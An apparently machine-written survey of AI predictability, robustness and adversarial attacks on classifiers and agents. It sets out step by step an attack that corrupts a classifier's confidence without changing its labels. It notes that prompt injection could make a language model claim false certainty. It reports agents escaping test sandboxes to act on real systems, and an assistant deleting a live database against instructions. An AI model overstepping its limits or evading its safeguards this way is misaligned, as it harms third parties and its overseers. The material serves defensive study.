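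- For the second, 100 other people had picked out the images that looked most and least like each category. A new group did far better than chance on the first kind and worse than chance on the second, although the classifier was equally confident about both.
- The third compared types of fooling image, with ten possible labels. Agreement was about 26 per cent for images made to fool a classifier of photographs, and close to the 10 per cent of pure guessing for images made to fool a classifier of handwritten digits.
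- In the fourth, participants saw three static-like images, newly made by a standard method, and picked the one that matched a label. They did no better than chance overall, and no single image beat chance either.
- The fifth used 20 images that had fooled at least nine of ten classifiers. People beat chance with random alternatives but fell below it when the alternatives shared features with the image.

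Firestone was one of the reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the published reviews include a long reply that is evidently his. He argues that the 2019 paper aimed only to refute the claim that fooling images are *totally* unrecognisable, and that the new averages still refute it. He compares this to a diet on which 95 per cent of people lose some weight, which nobody could call totally ineffective even if each person lost only a pound.

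He is right that people's guesses carry some information, as the statistical significance shows and the reanalysis confirms. But for most of these images they carry little, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on a person's forecasts. The result also depends heavily on who picks the images and the alternatives. An attacker picks the images and could discard any that people see through. Zhou and Firestone raise the possibility of refining attacks this way, and say they couldn't tell in advance which images people would decipher.

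### Foreseeing a failure before it happens

Even perfect guessing in these experiments would not show that people can predict failures in use. The participants knew that the machine had given a surprising answer, whereas a driver looking at a road sign has to work out whether the machine will misread it. The experiments also used only images on which an attack had already succeeded. For example, the classifier had given every photograph with noisy corners the attacker's label with more than 75 per cent confidence. Without failed attacks for comparison, the results can't show whether people can tell successful attacks from failed ones.

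*When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) tested people on ordinary photographs that consistently fool many classifiers, such as a bird whose shadow makes it look like a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella that a machine might call a broom. Participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify, and in three further experiments they also predicted how. In a fifth experiment, they could still predict the errors when the images appeared one at a time in a stream instead of in pairs.

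*When will AI misclassify?* is the best evidence that people can foresee errors, and it suggests that they have a sense of how hard a picture is to classify. But it used unaltered photographs that were hard for visible reasons, so it doesn't show that people would notice a normal-looking sign with a faint pattern across it.

Another difficulty is that most alarms can be false when failures are rare. Suppose a supervisor correctly sorts 74 per cent of a classifier's failures and 74 per cent of its successes, and the classifier fails on one image in 100. Out of 1,000 images, the supervisor will flag about 7 of the 10 failures and about 257 of the 990 successes, so fewer than 3 in 100 alarms will be real. A laboratory test with equal numbers of failures and successes hides this problem.

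Explanations might help people spot a classifier's errors. Folke, Li and colleagues had earlier found that people tend to assume an AI decides the way they do. Their *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) tested whether showing people examples or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier's decision, could correct this assumption. Both helped participants catch errors, and the maps helped more, but the benefits of the two did not add up when they were combined.

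*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online study in which saliency maps taught people about some features the classifier was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images. What a map reveals depends on when the viewer gets it. In a later experiment on guessing a classifier's answers to 89 photographs, *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) made each map from the pixels that help the AI reach a particular prediction. Such a map comes from the model itself, so it may help someone check an answer without helping them predict the next one.

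Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher attacks that change every pixel by a tiny amount, such as the well-known one that makes a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. They think such attacks matter less in practice because a small rotation or change of size usually restores the right label. But a file sent directly to a classifier may never be rotated or photographed, and looking at it would do little to help a person predict the error.

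Subtle changes to images affect people slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, participants briefly saw altered photographs and chose between the true class and the class the attack aimed at. They chose the attacker's class more often than when the same pattern of changes was flipped upside down, which mostly removes its effect on machines. Google DeepMind (2024), describing research on this effect, explains that people can act on signals too weak for them to notice consciously. This sensitivity is unlikely to help supervisors predict a machine's errors, because they can't report a suspicion they aren't aware of.

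### What the system's confidence reveals

KataGo's own estimates of its chances of winning gave almost no warning of its defeats. A classifier's confidence can give a better warning, depending on how far the attacker pushes the image. This confidence reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between two labels, so an attack that only just pushes the image across the boundary produces a wrong label with low confidence. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers can catch this error.

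An attacker who keeps altering an input can also make the classifier highly confident in its wrong answer. The textured objects in Zhou and Firestone's experiments had all fooled a classifier with more than 95 per cent confidence from at least three viewpoints, and the fooling images that Dujmović and colleagues took from the same collection had done so with over 99 per cent. A high confidence score is therefore not evidence that an image is free of tampering.

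Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attacker can also ruin the confidence and leave every answer as it was. Their attack handles one image at a time:

1. Find the small change to each pixel that would raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already gives.
2. If that label is wrong, apply the change. If it is right, apply the opposite change, which lowers the confidence.
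3. Check the label. If it has changed, halve the size of the alteration and try again, up to 15 times. If no size works, leave the image alone.

The third step guarantees that the labels, and so the accuracy, stay the same. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the changes directly. An attacker without a copy calculates them on other models and only needs to see which label the target model gives.

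### How the attack defeats a rejection rule

Suppose a bank's software reads the amounts on cheques from customers' photographs. It accepts any reading with a confidence of at least 0.80 and sends the rest to a clerk. Of ten cheques, it reads eight correctly, each with a confidence of 0.90, and misreads two, each with 0.60. An attacker who can alter the photographs on their way to the bank could lower the confidence of the eight correct readings to 0.70 and raise that of the two wrong ones to 0.90. Alternatively, the attacker could raise the confidence of the wrong readings in the same way and leave the correct ones alone.

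| | No attack | All ten altered | Only the two misread cheques altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts the software reads correctly | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Accepted automatically | 8 right | 2 wrong | 8 right, 2 wrong |
| Sent to the clerk | 2 wrong | 8 right | None |
| Brier loss of the confidence | 0.08 | 0.234 | 0.17 |
| Lowest loss for someone who knows about the attack but sees only the confidence | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

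The first option looks worse because it makes the bank accept exactly the cheques it should reject. But the scores still separate correct readings from wrong ones, so anyone who finds out can reverse the rule and trust only the low scores. The second option alters fewer photographs and leaves ten identical scores, so the bank cannot use them to tell which readings are correct.

### What the attack did to real classifiers

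Galil and El-Yaniv tested five classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. For each possible confidence cut-off, they calculated the error rate among the accepted answers, then averaged these rates. If confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, this average would equal the classifier's overall error rate, because rejecting answers by confidence would be like rejecting them at random.

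ResNet50, a common design, is wrong on 24.0 per cent of the photographs. Without an attack, its average error rate among accepted answers was 7.0 per cent. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.005, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised this rate to 43.7 per cent, far worse than accepting answers at random would give. The attacker had no access to the model and developed the attack on ten other copies of ResNet50. The same attack on EfficientNetB0, a different design, raised the rate from 6.9 to 18.5 per cent, and changes of up to 0.05 raised it to 30.1 per cent.

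With a copy of EfficientNetB0, the attacker needed only 0.005 to reach 55.3 per cent. The worst possible figure for a classifier with its accuracy is 55.8 per cent, which would mean that every wrong answer had higher confidence than every right one. A user who took the most confident 20 per cent of answers would get almost only errors. As with the cheques, someone who knew this could reverse the ranking and find nearly all the errors more easily than before the attack.

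Some classifiers learn during training when to decline an answer, and the attack also worked against one of these. A version trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs accepted 77.8 per cent of images and was wrong on only 0.67 per cent of those. Under attack, with the share of accepted images held the same, it was wrong on 8.29 per cent. This was almost the maximum possible, 8.30 per cent, because the classifier was wrong on 6.46 per cent of all images. It had rejected about nine in ten of its errors before the attack but accepted practically all of them under attack, so the user would have been better off with no rejection rule.

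Averaging the answers of several models made the attack harder, but only when the changes were tiny. At a change size of 0.0005, against an attacker with full access, the average error rate among accepted answers was 26.9 per cent for one ResNet50 and 13.4 per cent for ten together. At 0.005, the rates were 55.5 and 51.1 per cent, so using ten times the computing gave almost no protection.

The smallest changes may not work outside a laboratory. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness per colour, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving the picture this way would round away a change of 0.0005, so an attack that small works only if the attacker can pass exact numbers to the model. Changes of 0.005 or more can at least partly survive rounding.

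The attacker also has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv accept that this is a weakness for large attacks, but suggest that the attacker could use a more accurate model's predictions in place of the correct answers, or could ignore the truth and favour one label. In their example, a company lends to the applicants whose repayment its model predicts most confidently. Someone who wants to bankrupt the company can raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal, without knowing who will repay. Monitoring the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack, because the accuracy wouldn't change.

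All of these systems classify images. A language model asked to state its confidence generates that statement from the same text as its answer, so a prompt injection could tell it to give a wrong answer and claim certainty. The attacker would not need to calculate pixel changes. If a system sends only answers with low stated confidence to a person, the wrong answer would then go unreviewed.

### Does robust training protect the confidence?

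Galil and El-Yaniv tested whether adversarial training protects a model's confidence as well as its labels. They compared an ordinary EfficientNetB0 with one trained by a version of the method designed mainly to improve accuracy on normal photographs. They conclude that this training gives no significant protection, but their figures are more mixed. The table gives the average error rate among accepted answers, so lower is better.

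| Largest change to a pixel | Attacker has a copy: ordinary | Attacker has a copy: adversarially trained | No copy: ordinary | No copy: adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 7.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.0005 | 29.2% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.005 | 55.3% | 57.0% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
| 0.05 | – | – | 30.1% | 29.6% |

Adversarial training halved the damage from the weaker attack when the attacker had a copy of the model, and cut it by about a third when the attacker had no copy and the change size was 0.005. In both cases, the benefit disappeared at the largest changes. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the training failed to help because it uses large changes, while theirs are small. But the gains came at the smaller changes, which is evidence against this explanation. A more likely reason is that the training makes a model's output shift less for each small step in the input,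 which slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

With no attack, the adversarially trained model's confidence estimates were slightly worse than the ordinary model's. Its average error rate among accepted answers was higher (see table), and so was its Brier score, at 0.337 against 0.322. Part of the difference comes from its lower accuracy, 76.6 per cent against 77.7. These Brier scores add up the squared gaps for all 1,000 labels, so they aren't comparable with the Brier losses elsewhere in this report. When attackers had no copy of the model, its Brier score was better than the ordinary model's at an attack size of 0.005 (0.421 against 0.470) but worse at 0.05 (0.686 against 0.585).

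The average error rate depends only on the order of the confidences, so it measures discrimination. Neither it nor the Brier score isolates calibration. A single pair of models is also too little evidence to tell whether robust training generally improves or harms calibration. The comparison does show that a model with robust labels can still have confidence that isn't robust.

### Damage to predictability alone

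Galil and El-Yaniv's attack separates predictability from robustness more clearly than the earlier examples. The attacked classifiers are perfectly robust by the first section's measure, the drop in accuracy when inputs change, because their accuracy does not drop. They also give each attacked image the same label as before. But a user who relies on the stated confidence can no longer tell correct answers from wrong ones.

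An attack on confidence also reduces the accuracy of the whole system once the confidence controls something. If the clerk at the bank makes no mistakes, the bank gets all ten amounts right before the attack, because the clerk corrects the two that the software misread. After either version of the attack, the bank gets only eight right, although the software is as accurate as before. An engineer would miss this fault by testing the software alone, but would find it by testing the software and clerk together.

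Attacking the classifier's confidence reduces predictability only for observers who use that confidence. Someone who judges by eye whether a photograph is hard to classify would make the same forecasts before and after the attack, because the changes are too small to see. For the same reason, that person could not predict failures caused by an invisible attack on the label. An outside assessor that uses the weather or the type of sign would also be unaffected, unless its inputs included the classifier's confidence.

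## How predictable are systems that nobody is attacking?

A man travelling to a family funeral asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. When he did, the airline refused the discount because its actual policy ruled out refunds after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues include the case in a collection of AI failures. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot or the question, but the customer could not tell from the answer that it was wrong.

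### Why a frozen model still surprises people

A model whose parameters no longer change can be unpredictable for two main reasons, according to *Liability regimes in the age of AI*. One is that its training data may not represent the conditions it meets in use. If a road-sign classifier has to handle five levels of light and five distances, 25 photographs of a sign cover every combination. With ten conditions of five settings each, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations, and no developer will photograph them all. For the missing combinations, the model's answer depends on how the learning algorithm happened to generalize from the photographs it had.

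The other reason is overfitting, where a model follows its training examples too closely, including their accidental details. For example, when fitting a curve to dots on a page, a smooth curve that passes near all of them gives sensible values in between, but one that bends to hit every dot exactly can swing wildly between two neighbours. A tiny change in the input can then cause a large change in the output. Attackers exploit this weakness, but ordinary inputs can also trigger it by chance.

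A developer who knows that the training photographs contain no snow can predict that the model will do poorly in snow, but not which wrong label it will give. Errors from overfitting are harder to foresee because they occur on inputs that resemble the training data.

Running the same task twice can also give different results. Some models keep an internal state, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the word with the highest score, which should make every run identical. Rabanser and colleagues used zero wherever they could, and results still varied. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server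 groups its users' requests in ways that change the order. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes after that word may also change.

Finally, the model may be frozen while the things around it change. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing to the machine, though no single component appears to have failed.

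### Twelve measurements of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know how much this matters for AI agents. They surveyed how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other safety-critical systems. They found the same four concerns under various names and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
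| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Kinds of action | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same, when data formats and tool names change |
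| | Prompt | The same, when someone rephrases the instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How minor the violations are when they occur |

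Their robustness score is a ratio of accuracies, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the difference. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75, and one that falls from 40 to 20 per cent scores 0.5, although both lose 20 points. Because the ratio compares averages, it does not always reflect changes in which tasks an agent solves. An agent that solves the first five of ten tasks with one wording and the last five with another would score a perfect 1.

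The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would get an excellent average.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the researchers left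 out 24 in which others had found errors.

Each agent did every task five times. It also received five paraphrases of each instruction, which another language model had written. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, or changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

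### What two years of new models changed

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose much less. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than the open web does, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success on each attempt at a task has an outcome consistency of only 0.04 on that task. Over five attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8 per cent chance of succeeding every time. A salesperson who can retry a demonstration will therefore see much better results than a customer who depends on the agent daily. If an airline used such an agent to decide claims, two passengers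 with identical claims could get opposite decisions.

Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But an agent that fails every time also has an outcome consistency of 1, which they think is why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. A consistency score, like a low unpredictability score, means little without the agent's accuracy.

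Failing tools and changed formats hardly affected most agents, but rephrased instructions affected some of them a good deal, especially on GAIA. For example, "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan", which wouldn't confuse a person. On τ-bench, both versions lead to the same few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, a misreading can lead to a different web search, and every later step builds on the results. Agents may have scored well on faults and formats partly because the disturbances were mild. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some common disturbances, such as a new version of software that an agent depends on.

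Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models. On GAIA, newer models became better at estimating their overall success rate but not at telling which questions they would get wrong. Their better calibration therefore doesn't help someone who has time to check only a tenth of the answers choose which ones to check.

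Some of these gains started from a very low base. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident. The newer Claude models were the only ones to improve, and their gains were modest. For most models, discarding the tasks they were least confident about raised accuracy no more than discarding tasks at random, though it helped modestly more for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat useful for choosing which tasks to discard.

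The researchers also scored the agents on all 50 airline tasks, including those with faulty answer keys. Measured predictability was worse, and calibration worsened the most. When the key was wrong, an agent that solved the task correctly and reported high confidence counted as overconfident. Errors in a test can therefore account for some of the unpredictability it measures.

Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong amount in a charge or refund.

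### How far to trust these results

The study excludes adversarial attacks, so its robustness scores don't measure resistance to a hostile customer. Its predictability scores come only from the agent's rating of itself, and an outside assessor might rate the agent more accurately. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because companies that sell access to leading models don't expose the internal numbers that other methods need, so most customers can use only self-ratings.

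They acknowledge that two sets of tasks cover a small part of what agents do, that they tried only one software set-up for each, and that a language model used as a judge makes mistakes. Their choice of metrics is also partly subjective. The τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks, so each task counts for nearly 4 per cent of the total, however often an agent repeats it.

A temperature of zero may make agents look steadier than they are in normal use. But the researchers couldn't set a temperature for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Those models ran on the companies' default settings, so part of their variation may come from ordinary random sampling, which weakens comparisons of their consistency with that of other models.

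Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated, but reply that agents are far from that point and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks. The point about benchmarks is weaker, because a company cares about its own tasks, and if an agent gets 99.9 per cent of those right, harder tasks elsewhere don't make it less dependable. The reply does hold for tasks that agents complete 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

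They also argue that their tests would have given early warning of several public failures, including one in which an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the failures after the failures had happened.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Low consistency means that some failures would disappear if the agent tried again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how large this share is. They ran each task many times, at least 30 in most experiments, and split the error into two parts:

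error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, so it measures mistakes that a model makes every time. Variance is the scatter of individual results around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

For programming tasks, they checked which automatic tests the agent's code passed. Two hypothetical agents could each pass half of ten tests on average, but agent A always passes the same five and fails the others, while agent B passes each test half the time. The table gives averages per test.

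| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For pass-or-fail results like these, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would turn into a success on another run. The variance equals the lowest Brier loss that anyone could achieve when forecasting whether the agent will pass each test. One round of testing is enough to find every failure of agent A, but no amount of testing can show which test agent B will fail next.

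An agent can have high incoherence and still be easy to predict. If it passes each test 99 per cent of the time and its failures are all random, its error-incoherence is 0.99, but a forecast that it will pass is right 99 per cent of the time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of the error was random. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder tasks, so the team also split runs of the same task at the median length. The random share of the error was much higher in the longer half, though accuracy was similar in both.

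The comparison rules out differences between tasks, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors. A run may be long because it has already gone wrong. Allowing models more reasoning improved their accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence in all but Sonnet 4, which fits this explanation. It may also explain how reasoning models could be more reliable overall in Rabanser and colleagues' study even though their longest runs are the most erratic.

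As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors of every kind. The random share of the remaining errors fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their systematic error shrank much faster than their random error.

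Averaging several answers removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging suits questions better than actions, because an agent that has already sent a payment can't average it with other attempts. Copies of one model also share its systematic errors. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If three agents each fail one time in ten, all three will fail together in one case in a thousand if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if they always fail on the same cases.

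Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of more capable AI on hard tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data only partly support this, because their tasks mostly had a known right answer and, in their view, none gave models a badly specified goal. They warn that systematic error could come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. They didn't investigate why incoherence grows, but they suggest one reason is that random errors accumulate over a sequence of steps unless something corrects them.

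### What people expect a model to get right

If a system can't reliably flag its own failures, its users may try to predict them from how hard a task looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether that works. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and everyday transformations of text such as reordering a list. They also surveyed people on how often they expected an average person to fail each item, and used the answers to score its difficulty from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for example, scored about 35.

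The models made more errors on items that people rated as harder, but almost no level was easy enough that a model could be trusted completely. Even at the easiest level, no LLaMA model got 60 per cent of answers right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy items. One of the few safe areas was GPT-4's answers to science questions, which were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

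Early models often responded without answering the question, so users could at least tell that something was wrong. Later models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Avoidance also didn't increase much as questions got harder. In one respect the oldest models were easier to predict, because they failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183 and so nobody used them for sums. People who have seen a later model add 50-digit numbers will trust it with "Add 3913 and 92", but the paper gives this as an example of a prompt that such a model might get wrong even though it gets "3913 + 92 =" right.

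In a second survey, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones as correct. These mistakes were rare enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can verify quickly. People recognised the hard questions as hard, but they didn't reject answers to them more often.

These results are out of date, since the models are from 2020 to 2023. The study also left out systems that use outside tools or long reasoning, and an assistant that runs a calculator shouldn't fail at addition in the same way. Most participants were non-experts, and a chemist would catch more wrong answers about chemistry. The method would still work on current models. It tests whether there is any range of tasks in which a person can stop checking the answers, which can't be seen from average accuracy.

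### Judging a model by the answers people have seen

People also form expectations from experience. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

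For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes followed patterns. A small language model trained on the data predicted which pairs would change someone's belief with a discrimination of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. The baseline estimated the chance of a change at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

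Such generalising can make a better model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. The user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only the arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. The user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do any mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions, of which it answers 200 correctly. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If wrong answers do more harm, the weaker model is the better choice.

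Vafa and colleagues checked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's estimated beliefs about each model matched its actual results. They varied how much confidence a user would demand before relying on a model.

| Model | Score when users demand 50% confidence | Score when users demand 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466, the lowest of eight | 0.392, the highest |
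| GPT-4 | 0.569, the highest | 0.379, the lowest |

The reversal should be read with caution because the scores in the second column differ by only 0.013 from best to worst, and each rests on 500 random pairs of questions. At a threshold of 99 per cent, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. Scores near 0.38 or 0.39 mean that people gave every model a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly. The beliefs were also the small language model's predictions, and the survey had asked about an unnamed model. The sounder conclusion is that GPT-4 was right more often, but people were no better at predicting its mistakes than those of other models.

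Recent work suggests that users still misjudge what AI systems will do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reviews research in which people assumed that a model's code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs, and in which users of an AI assistant expected it to follow fixed rules. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tendency to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, with no middle ground. People whose first experiences exposed a system's weaknesses then underestimated it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people before and after an image-making task how well they could do it with a chatbot. It concluded that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the system's performance, which would make user satisfaction weak evidence that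 a product works.

People are not much better at predicting their own use of AI. In all four task categories in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI more often than they had predicted. The gap was significant for 8 of 12 easy task variants and 3 of 12 difficult ones. Almost nobody expected to use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54 per cent did. Participants also overestimated how much AI would help with simple tasks. A developer who tests only the uses that customers predict may miss much of a product's real use.

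### When a test reached other people's systems

In 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents had affected real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Pan and colleagues, citing reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others, describe agents that got past the barriers around a test or used an outside connection that the testers had left available. The testers had reduced or switched off the agents' ordinary safeguards, so these incidents don't show how the same models behave in a finished product.

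Pan and colleagues identify failures at four levels. The agent found a way out of the test environment, which was a technical fault. Its operating loop should have stopped it at the intended boundary but did not. It then took unauthorised actions on real systems, and its ability to do so exposed weak oversight of the test. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm in this case but left the other three faults in place.

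The testers' failure to predict the agents' behaviour became a security problem for another organisation. They had set out to learn what the agents could do, and they learned some of it from damage outside the test. The owners of the affected systems had suffered a break-in, and it made little difference to them that nobody had chosen them as a target. A threat model starts from what an attacker wants, but no person wanted to get into these systems, so the owners couldn't have forecast the intrusion from anyone's motives. They also had no reason to know that a test was under way.

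Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving it no more authority than untrusted software. Permissions and checks that the agent can't override should enforce these limits. Designers can set them without predicting what the agent will try. They only need to decide what it must never be able to do, which in a hacking test includes reaching any computer outside the test.

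The incidents can't show how common such failures are. Pan and colleagues use accounts of AI incidents only to classify causes, not to calculate rates, because such accounts seldom include the number of runs or hours of operation. Three intrusions would be more alarming in a hundred tests than in a million.

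## Can making a system less predictable make it more secure?

An attacker can practise against a system that always gives the same answer to the same input. A spammer, for example, can work out which words a filter looks for and leave them out. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) proposed adding randomness both when the filter learns and when it checks each message, so that the spammer can't know exactly what to avoid. In Yang's experiments on spam and network intrusions, the added randomness made an existing method harder to evade.

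Whether randomness helps depends mainly on what each attempt costs the attacker. It also depends on what the attacker is assumed not to know.

### Keeping a key secret instead of a design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published the principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and replacing a leaked key is much easier than inventing a new cipher. For a randomised classifier, this means assuming that attackers know everything about the model and how the defence uses randomness, except the result of the random draw for each input.

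*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes a defence that relies on a secret key. Software encrypts each file before passing it to the model, so attackers who know the method but not the key can't reproduce the model's input. If the key leaked, the developers would presumably have to retrain the model, because it was trained on files encrypted with the old key.

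The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. A wrong key normally reveals nothing about a message, but an attacker who can't guess a randomised classifier's random draw can still succeed with an alteration that fools it under most draws.

### Random changes to the input

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) randomly transformed each image before classifying it. This raised a network's accuracy under one attack from 0 to 98.3 per cent, but the attack was designed for the network without the transformations. Later researchers overcame the defence by including the same transformations in their attack and looking for alterations to the image that worked on average, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recount in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

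Attackers can discover the randomness by submitting the same input twice and getting different answers. In a simulation in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), attackers who did this and discarded the inconsistent results raised their attack rate by 16.7 per cent.

Randomness is more useful against attackers who have no copy of the model and must learn from its scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes how random changes to the input make the score an attacker sees differ from the true one. These changes may also alter the label the model gives an ordinary image. Altering only the reported score keeps the label unchanged, but it also misleads honest users who rely on the score.

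### Random choice among models

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game. They prove that the game has no equilibrium if both sides use fixed strategies, because once the defender has trained a classifier against the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one. They also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. The attacker in the proof knows both classifiers and how often the system uses each, but not which one it will use next.

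In one illustration, an attacker can alter eight points so that a simple classifier mislabels them. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. Using each of two classifiers half the time leaves two attacks that always work and nine that work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

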